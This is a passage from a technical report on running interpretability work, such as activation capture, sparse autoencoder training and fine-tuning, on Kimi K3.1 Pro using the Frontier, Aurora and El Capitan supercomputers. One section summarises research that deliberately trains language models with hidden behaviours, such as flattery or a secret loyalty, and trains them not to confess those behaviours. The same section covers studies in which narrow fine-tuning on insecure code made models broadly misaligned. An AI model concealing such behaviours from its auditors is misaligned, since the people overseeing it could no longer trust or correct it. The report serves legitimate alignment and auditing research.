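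El Capitan has the largest starting quota. LLNL, the laboratory that runs it, gives each user 500 TB and offers 2,000 TB on request, plus 300 TB of archive space. On Tuolumne, a much smaller related system, users get 50 TB by default and 100 TB on request. El Capitan also has Rabbits, boxes of solid-state drives installed next to the compute nodes. Lockwood counts 704 of them, or one for every 16 nodes. By default, a job gets about 200 GB of Rabbit storage per node, so holding the activations from one layer of K3.1 Pro would take 215 nodes. The system erases this storage when the job ends. Test users can request larger temporary file systems that span several Rabbits.

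Applicants to INCITE, DOE's largest programme for awarding time on Frontier and Aurora, must estimate how much temporary and archival storage each milestone will need, and when. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* also require "specific justification" if a project's temporary data will exceed 1 PB at any point. One petabyte holds 23 layers of the worked study, so a team could save every fourth layer without having to provide that justification.

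### How long writing and rereading take

Projects share the file systems, so the table assumes that a team gets 1% of the peak rate. For DAOS, the peak covers only the 128 servers open to users, which ALCF (2025) rates at about 5 TB/s for reading and 4.5 TB/s for writing. The 1% share seems realistic, because Velusamy copied 200 GiB into DAOS from a single Aurora node at 38 GiB/s, slightly under 1% of the peak write rate.

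| | One layer (43 TB), write / read | All 93 layers (4.0 PB), write / read |
|---|---|---|
| Orion disks | 16 / 13 minutes | 24 / 20 hours |
| DAOS | 16 / 14 minutes | 25 / 22 hours |
| Flare | 1.8 / 1.8 hours | 7 / 7 days |

Storage speed hardly matters when capturing one layer. At 25% of peak, 64 Frontier nodes would take about seven hours to capture the activations and would write only 1.7 GB a second. Capturing all the layers at that pace would produce about 160 GB a second, over three times the assumed share of Orion, and the nodes would spend most of their time waiting to write. Running the same job on 16 nodes would avoid this by writing 40 GB a second over 28 hours, for the same number of node-hours. On Aurora, whose nodes have a higher peak rate, 64 nodes capturing every layer could produce about 500 GB a second. That is more than three-quarters of Flare's peak, so the run would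 need DAOS or far fewer nodes.

Training an SAE with a larger dictionary takes more arithmetic per token, so the activations can be read more slowly. With a million features, a Frontier node running at 25% of peak processes about 0.06 GB of activations a second. With 16,000 features, each token takes a sixty-fourth of the arithmetic, so the node must read 3.8 GB a second to stay at 25% of peak. Lieberum and colleagues needed more than 1 GiB a second for a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B. They often trained several SAEs on the same activations, so they set up servers that read each batch from disk once and passed it to all the training jobs.

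### Why the order and the file size matter

Neighbouring tokens in a text have related activations. If a program read saved vectors in their original order, a batch of 4,096 would come from only two texts of 2,048 tokens each, and each training step would adjust the SAE to suit those two texts. Researchers therefore shuffle the vectors so that each batch draws on many texts.

Picking vectors at random from the disk would require 3 billion separate reads of 14 KB each per pass in the worked study. Behlendorf and Faaland (2023) explain in *Rabbit Storage for El Capitan* that parallel file systems are not designed for large numbers of small random reads. They report that one machine-learning run with 1,000 trainers crashed Sierra, El Capitan's predecessor.

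Saving each text in its own file would also create too many small files. At 2,048 tokens per text, one layer would need about 1.5 million files, more than Flare's default limit, and shorter texts would need more. Orion keeps the first 256 KB of every file on its metadata servers and the next part, up to 8 MB, on flash, so small files fill the parts of the system with the least room. Frenza and colleagues describe keeping flash usage under control as "an on-going battle" even with the purge.

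DeepMind's solution was to collect about a million vectors in memory, shuffle them, and save them in large files, called shards, of 10 to 20 GiB. The same scheme would suit K3.1 Pro, since a million of its vectors take 14.3 GB in BF16. The worked study would then produce about 3,000 files, or 279,000 for all 93 layers, both within Flare's default limit. By default, Orion stores most of a shard this size on a single storage target, so a team would get its speed by reading many shards at once.

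The million vectors in a shard may come from only about 500 texts, so each shard is still somewhat repetitive. A training program can mix in more texts by loading ten shards at a time into a 143 GB shuffle buffer in ordinary memory and drawing batches from all of them. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that perfect shuffling would not improve their SAEs much, but they did not test it.

Local drives can handle true random reads. The flash drives in Frontier's nodes have a combined peak throughput of over 75 TB a second and more than 15 billion random reads a second. Each node has about 3.8 TB of flash, so a dozen could hold the worked study's data for the length of a job.

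### Training while the model runs

A team can also generate activations during training and store almost nothing on disk. Llama Scope trained its SAEs this way because loading saved activations would have been the main bottleneck. Llama 3.1 8B filled a buffer with activations, and the program shuffled them before training the SAE on them. Once the SAE had used half the buffer, the model refilled it and the program shuffled again. The disk held only text, which takes two to four bytes per token, or at most 12 GB for the worked study.

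Streaming is unlikely to produce worse SAEs, because the vectors are the same ones the team would have saved. The only loss is that the program shuffles them within the buffer instead of across the whole dataset. However, the team must regenerate the activations to train any later SAE. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They preferred storage because they wanted to retrain SAEs at will, but they noted that streaming is better if disk space is short or if a team knows all its settings in advance.

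For one layer of K3.1 Pro, storing the activations is clearly better than streaming them. Capturing them takes at least twice as many node-hours as dense SAE training, and a team that streamed would have to repeat the capture for every training attempt and every pass over the same text.

Saving the activations from every layer would take 4 PB and avoid relatively little computation. Training 93 SAEs, one per layer, takes about 18,000 Frontier node-hours, while running the model again takes only 450 to 1,000, so each repeat would add 2.5% to 6%. With ideal sparse kernels, training would take about 3,100 node-hours and each repeat would add 15% to 33%, which makes storage more attractive. Streaming activations to all 93 SAEs at once would also require at least 93 nodes if each SAE had its own, in addition to the nodes running the model.

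As a compromise, the team could work through the model in four groups of about 23 layers, saving each group's 1 PB of activations and deleting them before capturing the next. The runs for the earlier groups can stop partway through the model, so the four captures use about as much compute as two and a half full ones. This keeps the project at about INCITE's threshold and lets the team retrain a group's SAEs as often as it likes before deleting its activations.

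Researchers can also recompute small sets of activations when they need them, for example to look at the texts on which a feature is most active. A million tokens take only about 0.15 Frontier node-hours at 25% of peak, plus the time to load the model. But a few features could activate differently than in the first run if the batch size changes.

### Saving less of the data

The other way to save space is to keep fewer bits or fewer tokens. In MXFP8, one layer takes 22 TB and all 93 take 2.1 PB. Rounding to this format changes an ordinary value by at most about 6%, and the squared error averages around 0.06% of the squared value. An SAE's reconstruction error is normally much larger. K3's experts were also trained with MXFP8 inputs, so the lost precision evidently matters little there.

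Neither point proves that 8-bit storage is safe for SAEs. In many language models, a few entries of each activation vector are far larger than the rest, and rounding errors in those entries could hide weak features. A team could test this by training two small SAEs on the same 100 million tokens, one with 16-bit vectors and one with 8-bit vectors, and comparing their errors and features. The 16-bit data would take up only 1.4 TB.

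Keeping one token in ten reduces storage to 4.3 TB for one layer and 400 TB for all 93 layers. It saves no computing, because the model still has to process the whole text. The SAE would train on only 300 million vectors, probably far too few for a dictionary of a million features, with a tenth as many examples of each rare concept. The loss should be smaller than the tenfold cut in data implies, because vectors from scattered tokens are less redundant than those from neighbouring tokens. Sampling makes more sense for probes, or for an initial check of which layers to capture in full.

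### Sharing the data with outside researchers

Few outside groups can run K3.1 Pro, so publishing its activations would be more useful to them than publishing a small model's. Both open-science facilities support Globus, a service for moving large datasets between institutions. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, one layer's activations would take about ten hours to transfer, and all 93 layers' about 37 days. OLCF allows each user three transfers at a time and advises packing thousands of small files together first, which is another reason to use large shards.

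Storing the data permanently is harder. Project leaders can share data with outside collaborators through Argonne's Eagle file system, but the default allocation there is also 1 TB, and it lasts two years. Kronos is meant for the project's own archive, though it has a directory that other Oak Ridge users can read.

The text used to produce the activations may also limit how they can be shared. ALCF bars personal information from its machines without special approval, and its disks are not encrypted. This matters for studies of how a model treats real users. McDougall and colleagues, for instance, took prompts from public collections of chat logs, which can contain names and other private details. A team would have to filter these out before capturing activations, since an activation computed from a private message may reveal some of its content.

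Most outside researchers could work with much less than the full data. The worked study's SAE takes about 30 GB in BF16. If it uses 64 features per token, a record of which features were active and how strongly would take about 1.2 TB for all 3 billion tokens, 1/37 the size of the original vectors. A team should also publish a few shards of raw activations, because this record leaves out whatever the SAE failed to capture. Others could then use the shards to train competing SAEs and check the first one's errors.

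## Can models of this size be fine-tuned on Frontier and Aurora?

Models of this size can probably be fine-tuned on Frontier and Aurora, although there seems to be no published example. Training a small add-on to a frozen copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about a dozen nodes on either machine. Changing all 2.8 trillion parameters would take nearly 200 Frontier nodes, or 2% of the machine. Neither method needs much computation, and researchers at Oak Ridge have run training steps on models with 1 and 1.7 trillion parameters. The main doubt is the software, because K3 has an unusual design and the training systems known to support it run on Nvidia GPUs.

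### Why safety researchers train flaws into models

To test whether a tool can find hidden flaws, researchers need models with known flaws. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country, and was further trained not to confess it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, it guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs. When a second AI model wrote varied text-completion prompts for the agent, it succeeded in 58%, the best result for any tool.

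SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. This is some evidence against using them for open-ended search, where they have seemed most promising. But the agent was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it sometimes failed to use good evidence from a tool.

The training method also affects what such tests find. Models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that learned from example conversations. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) warns that training can damage a model in ways that distort the test. The study retrained 80 flawed versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with a gentler method. The logit lens, which reads a middle layer through the model's output layer, got better at revealing the flaw in the versions whose general abilities recovered most. Narrow training can also leave traces that make a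 flaw unrealistically easy to find, a concern that motivated *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). A team working on K3.1 Pro should therefore plan to train several versions of each flaw.

A second reason to fine-tune is to see whether narrow training causes broad misbehaviour (emergent misalignment). Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and compared them with versions trained on secure code. They then had every model complete sentences unrelated to code, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. Only Qwen3-235B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 became more misaligned in both runs. On a ten-point scale, the two DeepSeek runs ended 3.1 and 4.4 points worse than their secure-code counterparts. Stopping training after eight of about 40 steps avoided the effect, and by then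 DeepSeek had learned at least 93% of the coding task.

Outside researchers have done this kind of study on DeepSeek-V3.1, which has well over 400 billion parameters, though K3.1 Pro is four times larger. The results also support studying large models, since a team that tested only models below 200 billion parameters would have seen the effect only occasionally. But two models are a small sample, and the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the effect in only one of two runs.

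Researchers also compare a model's internals before and after training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) measured how narrow fine-tuning shifted activations and found that the shifts on training prompts overlapped with those on unrelated test prompts. Activations from before the fine-tuning could also be used to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. On K3.1 Pro, such a comparison would need the fine-tuning and two capture runs, one before it and one after.

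### What full fine-tuning needs in memory

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, and it keeps several numbers for each one. Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*, count 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for Adam's two running averages. For K3.1 Pro that gives

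2.8 trillion parameters × 16 bytes = 44.8 TB

which would fill at least 88 Frontier nodes or 59 Aurora nodes before the program has stored a single activation. K3's 4-bit weights don't help here, because most training updates are too small to survive rounding to 4 bits.

A practical layout needs more. *Piper* (Dash and Wang, 2026) describes software for training MoE models on Frontier. The software combines pipeline and expert parallelism, and every device that works on a layer keeps its own copy of the layer's non-expert weights. At 16 bytes per parameter, the experts in one K3 layer take 474 GB and eight copies of the other weights add roughly 77 GB, so a single layer doesn't quite fit in a Frontier node's 512 GB. With two nodes per layer, the model would occupy 186 nodes. Aurora's larger nodes could hold one layer each, so the model would need 93, if the software can divide 896 experts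 unevenly among 12 devices.

Activations also take more space in models with many small experts. *X-MoE* (Yuan, Dash et al., 2025) reports that most of the activation memory in such models goes to the copies of each token that travel to the experts and back. In K3, every MoE layer sends 16 compressed vectors per token to the experts and gets 16 back. Together they take 229 KB in BF16, compared with 14 KB for the token's own vector. Over 92 layers and a batch of 131,072 tokens, these copies would take 2.8 TB. A program can discard and recompute them, but then it has to exchange tokens between devices six times per layer instead of four.

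Saving the full training state would almost fill the usual 50 TB quota on Frontier's file system. Vooturi and colleagues keep two such checkpoints, in case the program crashes while writing one. For a run of an hour or two, it makes more sense to save only the final weights, which take up 5.6 TB in BF16.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this. It freezes each original matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices that it trains:

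W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets the strength of the change. Schreiber and Goldstein used a rank of 32, and Sheshadri and colleagues used 64. One of K3's expert matrices has 3,584 × 3,072 = 11 million numbers. A rank-32 adapter for it has 32 × (3,584 + 3,072) = 213,000 numbers, or 1.9% as many. Only the adapter needs gradients and Adam's averages.

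Schreiber and Goldstein put adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. Doing the same for every expert in K3 would create about 53 billion trainable parameters, equal to 1.9% of the model's size. Restricting adapters to the attention layers and shared experts would leave about half a billion. The table shows the memory needed for weights and training state, assuming rank 32 and 16 bytes per adapter parameter.

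| Method for K3.1 Pro | Memory | Minimum Frontier nodes | Minimum Aurora nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 44.8 TB | 88 | 59 |
| LoRA on all experts, frozen weights in BF16 | 6.4 TB | 13 | 9 |
| LoRA without routed experts, frozen weights in BF16 | 5.6 TB | 11 | 8 |
| LoRA on all experts, frozen weights in 4 bits | 2.4 TB | 5 | 4 |
| LoRA without routed experts, frozen weights in 4 bits | 1.6 TB | 4 | 3 |

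For a first attempt, 16 Frontier nodes with BF16 weights would leave about 2 TB for activations.

LoRA has other advantages for interpretability. The original weights never change, so a team can switch the adapter off and capture the original model's activations in the same job. Many flawed models can also share one frozen copy of those weights. Fifty-six fully fine-tuned versions of K3.1 Pro would take 314 TB in BF16, while 56 of the smaller adapters would take about 56 GB. A team can also weaken a flaw after training by reducing α. Wang and colleagues recommend this because it moves the model back towards its original abilities, though the flaw may show up less often.

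But LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different results from the same data. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code both ways. A rank-32 adapter caused broad misalignment, but full fine-tuning didn't. The two methods moved the model's activations in opposite directions along the axis associated with misalignment. The paper treats this as an exception, since full fine-tuning has caused broad misalignment in other models. Still, a surprising LoRA result on K3.1 Pro would be more convincing if a team could repeat it with full fine-tuning.

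### How much computing it takes

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For 100 million tokens the total is

6 × 104 billion parameters × 100 million tokens ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is a tenth of the arithmetic needed to capture the worked study's activations. At 25% of peak, fine-tuning would take 45 node-hours on Frontier or 14 on Aurora. At 5%, it would take about 230 on Frontier. LoRA reduces the arithmetic by about a third because it skips the gradients for the frozen weights, but recomputing activations adds roughly the same amount back.

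Most safety experiments use less data than this. If each of the 5,400 insecure-code examples had 500 tokens, one run would process 2.7 million tokens and take about six Frontier node-hours even at 5% of peak. Loading the model and generating answers to test it would probably take longer than the training. *AuditBench* taught 14 behaviours through documents, using 40,000 for each. At 1,000 tokens per document, training K3.1 Pro on all 14 sets would take roughly 250 to 1,300 Frontier node-hours.

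### What researchers have trained on Frontier

The best-known result is from *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023). The models were dense, so every token used every parameter. Training reached 38.38% of peak speed with 22 billion parameters, 36.14% with 175 billion and 31.96% with a trillion. The largest model used up to 3,072 GPUs (384 nodes), counting each half of an MI250X as one GPU.

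These runs were speed tests and were never meant to finish training. Frontier trained the trillion-parameter model for only ten steps, but each step processed 1,600 texts. If the texts had 2,048 tokens each, the ten steps took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, three times as many as fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on 100 million tokens would take.

Dash and colleagues had to do a lot of porting. They converted Nvidia-specific code to AMD's equivalent, worked with AMD to get versions of missing libraries, and compiled some components in advance because the normal method failed on AMD's platform. Many of their trial configurations then ran out of memory.

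Sharded data parallelism is often the easiest way to train a model too large for one device. Each device stores a slice of every layer and collects the rest of the layer from the other devices just before using it. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) applied it to models with 10 and 20 billion parameters on up to 48 nodes. Keeping more of the traffic inside nodes made training up to 2.4 times as fast. Plain sharded data parallelism would fail for K3 because a whole layer takes 59 GB in BF16, leaving only 5 of each device's 64 GB for everything else.

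MoE training has been less efficient than dense training. Yuan and colleagues found that existing MoE software ran at under 10% of peak on Frontier's GPUs and ran out of memory on larger models. Their system trained a 545-billion-parameter model with 256 experts per layer on 128 nodes, but reached only about 5% of peak. Beyond 32 nodes, some exchanges between experts took more than ten times as long as average, probably in part because other users' jobs were congesting the network.

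Dash and Wang improved on this by keeping expert traffic within small groups of nearby nodes. *Piper* ran an 862-billion-parameter model on 64 nodes at about 21% of peak and a 1.7-trillion-parameter model on 128 nodes at about 17%. Both models used two experts per token, each with about 210 million parameters, whereas K3 uses 16 experts per token, each with 33 million. Dash and Wang found that models with many small experts trained more slowly, so K3 would probably run below 17%.

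Researchers have also trained much smaller scientific language models on Frontier. *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (2024) describes MatGPT, a model for materials science, and reports training speeds for versions with around a billion parameters.

### What researchers have trained on Aurora

Aurora has a better record of long training runs. Intel said in 2023 that Aurora had run a trillion-parameter model on 64 nodes, as part of an effort to build even larger scientific models (SiliconANGLE, 2023), but the completed models are far smaller. ALCF (2025) shows the training curve of AuroraGPT-7B, a scientific model with 7 billion parameters, over 2 trillion tokens. Thakur (2025) describes AuroraGPT as a planned series of increasingly powerful models, funded internally by Argonne.

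In the most detailed account, Vooturi and colleagues at Intel trained a 1-billion-parameter dense model and a 7-billion-parameter MoE model on 4 trillion tokens each, using 256 nodes. The MoE model averaged 67.0% on nine benchmarks, compared with 68.5% for OLMoE, a very similar model that another group had trained on slightly more of the same data. The similar scores suggest that the Intel software computes correctly over a long run, which a speed test doesn't measure.

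They also trained MoE models with 20, 100 and 220 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The largest has 240 small experts per layer and uses eight per token, so it is closer in design to K3 than *Piper*'s trillion-parameter models are. Speed per node stayed at about 90% when training scaled from 32 to 1,024 nodes. They don't report a percentage of peak, so these runs can't be used to compare Aurora's efficiency with Frontier's.

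| Source | Machine | Largest model | Training | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Frontier | 1 trillion, dense | Ten steps | 32% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Frontier | 545 billion, MoE | Speed test | About 5% |
| Dash and Wang | Frontier | 1.7 trillion, MoE | Speed test | About 17% |
| Vooturi and colleagues | Aurora | 220 billion, MoE | 100 billion tokens | Not reported |
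| ALCF | Aurora | 7 billion | 2 trillion tokens | Not reported |

Long runs on Aurora also exposed reliability problems. Some nodes crashed, and others kept running but produced invalid numbers that would have spread to the whole model. The file system could hang when thousands of processes loaded the same weights at once. Vooturi and colleagues therefore loaded the model once and broadcast it, and they kept spare nodes ready to replace faulty ones. A talk on the other project, *AuroraGPT*, lists similar problems and adds that existing training software did not natively support Aurora. A one-hour fine-tuning run on 16 nodes would face fewer hardware failures than a long run on hundreds of nodes, but it would still need software that works on Aurora.

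### How far this record applies to Kimi

The speed tests show that Frontier can hold and update more than a trillion parameters at once. They are weaker evidence that it can fine-tune a released model. Training from scratch lets researchers choose a design that suits the machine, as Dash and Wang did with their large experts. A speed test can also start from random weights, so a small error in one layer may go unnoticed. Fine-tuning K3 requires code that reproduces Moonshot's design exactly. According to SemiAnalysis, that design includes linear attention, attention residuals, compressed experts and an unusual activation function called SiTU-GLU, and the software needs a correct backward pass for each of them.

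Some of that code exists. According to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, Moonshot published three pieces of its training infrastructure with K3: MoonEP, FlashKDA and AgentEnv. LMSYS has trained K3 with Miles on Nvidia GPUs. A team on Frontier or Aurora could replace Nvidia-specific kernels with ordinary PyTorch operations, since PyTorch works out their backward pass automatically. This would be slow, but still practical for a small run. Training on 100 million tokens, which needs only tens of node-hours at normal efficiency, would take about 1,100 Frontier node-hours even at 1% of peak.

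Small batches are a less obvious problem. In a pipeline, the later stages sit idle at the start of each training step, until the first texts reach them, and again at the end, while the earlier stages finish the backward pass. Dash and colleagues give the ratio of idle time to useful time as

(p − 1)/m

where p is the number of stages and m is the number of small batches that pass through in one step. Their trillion-parameter run had 64 stages and 1,600 texts per step, so it lost about 4%. Schreiber and Goldstein used 128 examples per step. With 93 stages and one example per small batch, the ratio would be 72%, and the nodes would be idle for over 40% of the total time. A LoRA run with 16 stages would have a ratio of only 12%. Raising the batch size would help, but it could also change what the model learns, which is a poor trade for a team trying to reproduce an earlier result.

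K3.1 Pro also reasons before it answers, and training on short replies can impair this reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe models that, after being trained to give one-word answers, gave no explanation when asked. To avoid this, a team may need to include reasoning in its training examples or train on documents instead.

For LoRA, renting Nvidia GPUs is probably easier, since a few servers can hold the frozen weights. DOE's machines look more attractive for full fine-tuning, which needs at least 318 H200 GPUs to hold 44.8 TB. Renting 40 servers for a day of debugging would cost about $23,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. The same day on 186 Frontier nodes would use about 4,500 node-hours.

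A team could find most of the software problems before using that many nodes. It could start with Kimi Linear, the 48-billion-parameter model that K3 grew out of, which needs 768 GB for full fine-tuning and so fits on two Frontier nodes. For K3.1 Pro itself, the team could first check that adding LoRA leaves the model's outputs unchanged before training, as it should when LoRA's B matrix starts at zero, which it normally does. The team could then compare the gradients for a few hundred tokens with those from a rented Nvidia system. If they agree to within normal rounding differences, the backward pass is probably right.

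## Does the interpretability software run on AMD and Intel GPUs?

Most interpretability software is ordinary PyTorch code, and PyTorch runs on Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan. The program that runs the model is a bigger problem. Aurora comes with a working copy of vLLM, but it predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a team on Frontier would probably have to build its own copy. Nobody seems to have published a port of K3 for either machine's GPUs, so a team would have to write parts of the model in plain PyTorch. Generating text this way would be very slow, but the speed looks tolerable for capturing activations.

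### Four layers of software

PyTorch runs operations such as matrix multiplication on GPUs through AMD's ROCm platform on Frontier and El Capitan, and through Intel's XPU support on Aurora. Compiled kernels replace particular steps, such as attention, with faster versions. Inference servers such as vLLM and SGLang combine PyTorch and these kernels with code that batches texts and splits the model across GPUs. Interpretability libraries read or change activations, either inside a server or in a plain PyTorch model.

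| Layer | Frontier | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Version 2.10 recommended | Version 2.13 installed |
| Compiled kernels | FlashAttention works, but AMD's newest kernels target later GPUs | Intel versions of the main vLLM kernels |
| Inference servers | vLLM probably has to be built from source | vLLM 0.26.1 installed |
| Interpretability libraries | Should mostly run unchanged | Should mostly run once device names are changed |

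Whether a kernel is portable depends on the language it is written in. CUDA kernels run only on Nvidia GPUs unless someone translates them. Triton, a Python-like language, has compilers for all three vendors' GPUs, so Triton kernels often run on AMD and Intel hardware, though code tuned for one GPU can be slow on another.

The common interpretability libraries are built mainly on PyTorch. TransformerLens gives many models a shared set of named points where researchers can attach hooks, nnsight reads and edits activations in almost any PyTorch model, and SAELens trains and loads SAEs. PyTorch uses Nvidia's device name, "cuda", for AMD GPUs too, as the example scripts in OLCF's *PyTorch on Frontier* show. A library with that name written into its code can therefore still run on Frontier.

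According to ALCF's *PyTorch on Aurora*, users have to replace calls to torch.cuda with torch.xpu. Research code often looks for a "cuda" device and uses the CPU if it finds none. On Aurora, such code would run without an error but use none of the GPUs.

PyTorch Geometric, a library for neural networks on graphs, is an example of this split. ALCF's *PyG on Aurora* explains that the base library relies only on PyTorch and runs on Intel GPUs. Its optional fast operations support only CUDA and CPUs, so they can't use Aurora's GPUs. Interpretability libraries will probably behave the same way. Dense SAE training should work on either machine because it needs only matrix multiplications. The sparse kernels that could cut its compute up to sixfold would need testing first.

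The choice of library also matters less for SAE training than for capturing activations. Once a team has saved K3.1 Pro's activations, the SAE software doesn't have to load the model, whereas *vLLM-Lens* works only where vLLM can run it.

### Frontier

OLCF recommends PyTorch 2.10.0 with ROCm 7.1.1 and says the standard packages from PyTorch's website generally work. PyTorch counts each half of an MI250X as a separate GPU, for a total of eight per node. LLNL's *PyTorch AMD Systems Quickstart Guide* also recommends the public packages for the lab's MI250X systems and for El Capitan. Its example uses PyTorch 2.12 with ROCm 7.2.

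Software for the MI250X can arrive late. LUMI, a Finnish supercomputer with the same GPUs, could not support ROCm 7 at the start of 2026 because HPE had no compatible version of MPI, the standard software for passing messages between nodes (LUMI's *Changes after the update of January 2026* (2026)). Frontier no longer has this problem.

Frontier can run FlashAttention, which computes attention in one fused kernel without storing the full table of comparisons between tokens. OLCF gives instructions for building AMD's version. *Overview of AI Stack* (Yin, 2025) reports a speedup of about 20% and the ability to process texts four times as long. One of the two versions OLCF describes uses Triton, which suggests that other Triton kernels could also run on Frontier's MI250X GPUs.

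The sources disagree about whether vLLM supports the MI250X. vLLM's *GPU* page lists the MI200 series, which includes the MI250X, as supported, but the installation instructions in AMD's *vLLM inference and serving on ROCm* offer PyTorch packages only for the MI300 and MI350 generations and for consumer chips. vLLM's prebuilt packages are for ROCm 7.0 and 7.2.1, not the 7.1.1 that OLCF recommends, and may not work with other versions, according to vLLM's documentation. A team on Frontier will therefore probably have to compile vLLM from source, and the newest models may still not work.

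AMD's fastest kernels are in the AITER library, which speeds up MoE layers, normalization and the compressed attention that DeepSeek introduced. AMD's *vLLM V1 performance optimization* (2026) covers the MI300X, MI325X, MI350X and MI355X, but not the MI250X. SGLang's recipe for Kimi Linear, K3's 48-billion-parameter predecessor, also leaves out the MI250X but has options for the MI300X, MI325X and MI355X (SGLang). El Capitan's MI300A is from the same generation as the MI300X and MI325X, so it again has the best software to start from.

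The lack of fast MoE kernels should not slow the worked study much. Each expert processes about 2,300 tokens per batch, so each of its three matrix multiplications takes roughly 0.3 milliseconds even at peak speed, while starting a GPU operation takes around 0.01 milliseconds. A simple PyTorch loop over the experts would therefore keep the GPU reasonably busy. When generating text for one user, by contrast, each expert processes at most one token, so the start-up time dominates.

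### Aurora

Aurora has newer software than Frontier. Since 28 September 2026, its standard AI module has included PyTorch 2.13, an Intel version of Triton and vLLM 0.26.1, according to ALCF's *Aurora System Updates*. ALCF's vLLM build is useful because the vLLM project offers no prebuilt packages for Intel GPUs and describes its support for them as "basic model inference and serving." By default, PyTorch detects 12 devices per node.

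Many older programs for Intel GPUs also use an add-on, Intel Extension for PyTorch. Intel retired it at the end of March 2026 and recommends plain PyTorch, which supports Intel GPUs directly. ALCF listed the extension in its March software but not in September's, so older tutorials that import it will probably fail. ALCF had already replaced Intel's separate communication package with XCCL, which is built into PyTorch, and that change broke older scripts for multi-GPU jobs.

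PyTorch's built-in support for Intel GPUs is fairly complete. Intel (2026) reports that PyTorch's attention functions, the XCCL communication backend, and FSDP2 (PyTorch's method for sharding a model during training) all work on its GPUs. PyTorch reports that Llama 3 models were trained on Intel GPUs across about 2,000 processes with few changes to the training software. But Intel still lists production-ready support for vLLM and SGLang as future work, so a team should expect gaps when using either one.

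K3 may be hard to split across Aurora's nodes. ALCF's *Inference with vLLM on Aurora* recommends tensor parallelism over four or eight of a node's 12 devices, and says that the number of pipeline stages must divide the number of layers evenly. K3's 93 layers divide into 3 or 31 equal stages. Three nodes using eight devices each have 1,536 GB of memory, just short of the 1.56 TB in K3's files, and 31 nodes is far more than the model needs. LMSYS split K3 into eight unequal stages with SGLang, so not all pipeline software requires equal stages. A team would have to check whether Aurora's vLLM also supports unequal stages.

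ALCF's vLLM is also too old for K3.1 Pro. It dates from early August, and Moonshot released the model in November. ALCF has made major updates about every six months, so a team that didn't want to wait for the next one would have to compile a newer vLLM itself.

### Would the newest models run at all?

The support for Moonshot AI's K3 that vLLM released with the model didn't cover the GPUs in Frontier, Aurora or El Capitan, and SGLang's AMD support doesn't either. According to AMD's documentation, SGLang's general AMD images can't run K3. The documentation lists a single build, from a specific date, for the MI350 generation of GPUs.

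K3's linear attention, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), is the hardest part to port. Each of the 69 KDA layers keeps a table of numbers, its state S, which changes with every token:

Sₜ = AₜSₜ₋₁ + Bₜ

The layer computes A and B from token t. Each state depends on the previous one, so a simple program has to process the text one token at a time. Fast kernels divide the text into chunks and combine many updates into a few matrix multiplications. Moonshot's FlashKDA does this using CUTLASS, an Nvidia code library, so it won't run on AMD or Intel GPUs as it stands. vLLM has slower Triton code for some KDA steps and for attention residuals, and a port could start from that code.

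The simple program might be fast enough for the worked study. Texts of 2,048 tokens take about 141,000 steps across the 69 layers, but each step can process all 64 texts in the batch. If a step takes 0.3 milliseconds, the loop adds about 5 seconds to the 9 seconds that each of eight Frontier nodes spends on the batch at 25% of peak. Capture would then take about 700 node-hours instead of 450. The 0.3 milliseconds is a guess based on how much data the GPU must move, and a first version could easily be several times slower.

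K3.1 Pro adds sparse attention to 24 layers, which vLLM supported on release day with new code. The worked study could omit that code because its texts are too short for sparse attention to make a difference. It could also omit MoonEP, Moonshot's communication library, by keeping each layer inside one node and exchanging tokens with PyTorch's ordinary functions.

DeepSeek V4 also needs its own kernels, because it compresses its record of earlier text and uses an indexer to choose which parts each token attends to. Developers have code for the MI300X, but there seems to be none for the MI250X or Aurora's GPUs. Untuned code can be very slow. On AMD's newer MI355X, DeepSeek V4-Pro initially ran at less than a hundredth of the speed it reached 26 days later, according to SemiAnalysis, which measured a server answering requests. If activation capture slowed by a similar factor, 450 Frontier node-hours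 would become about 50,000, so a team should time a few batches before applying for an allocation.

### What has already run on these machines

The two largest published inference tests on Aurora ran Llama models with ExaServe, software that turns a batch job into a single inference service (Globus Labs' *ExaServe Framework Reference Card* (2026)). Scaling efficiency compares the measured speed with the speed perfect scaling would give as nodes and requests increase together.

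| Model | Aurora nodes | Copies of the model | Requests per second | Scaling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 256 | 3,072 | 27,100 | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 to 256 | 2 to 128 | Not reported | 67% |

The smaller model processed about 106 requests a second per node with no errors. Globus Labs counted requests rather than tokens, so the result can't be compared with Goodfire's 14,000 tokens a second or used to estimate how long a capture run would take.

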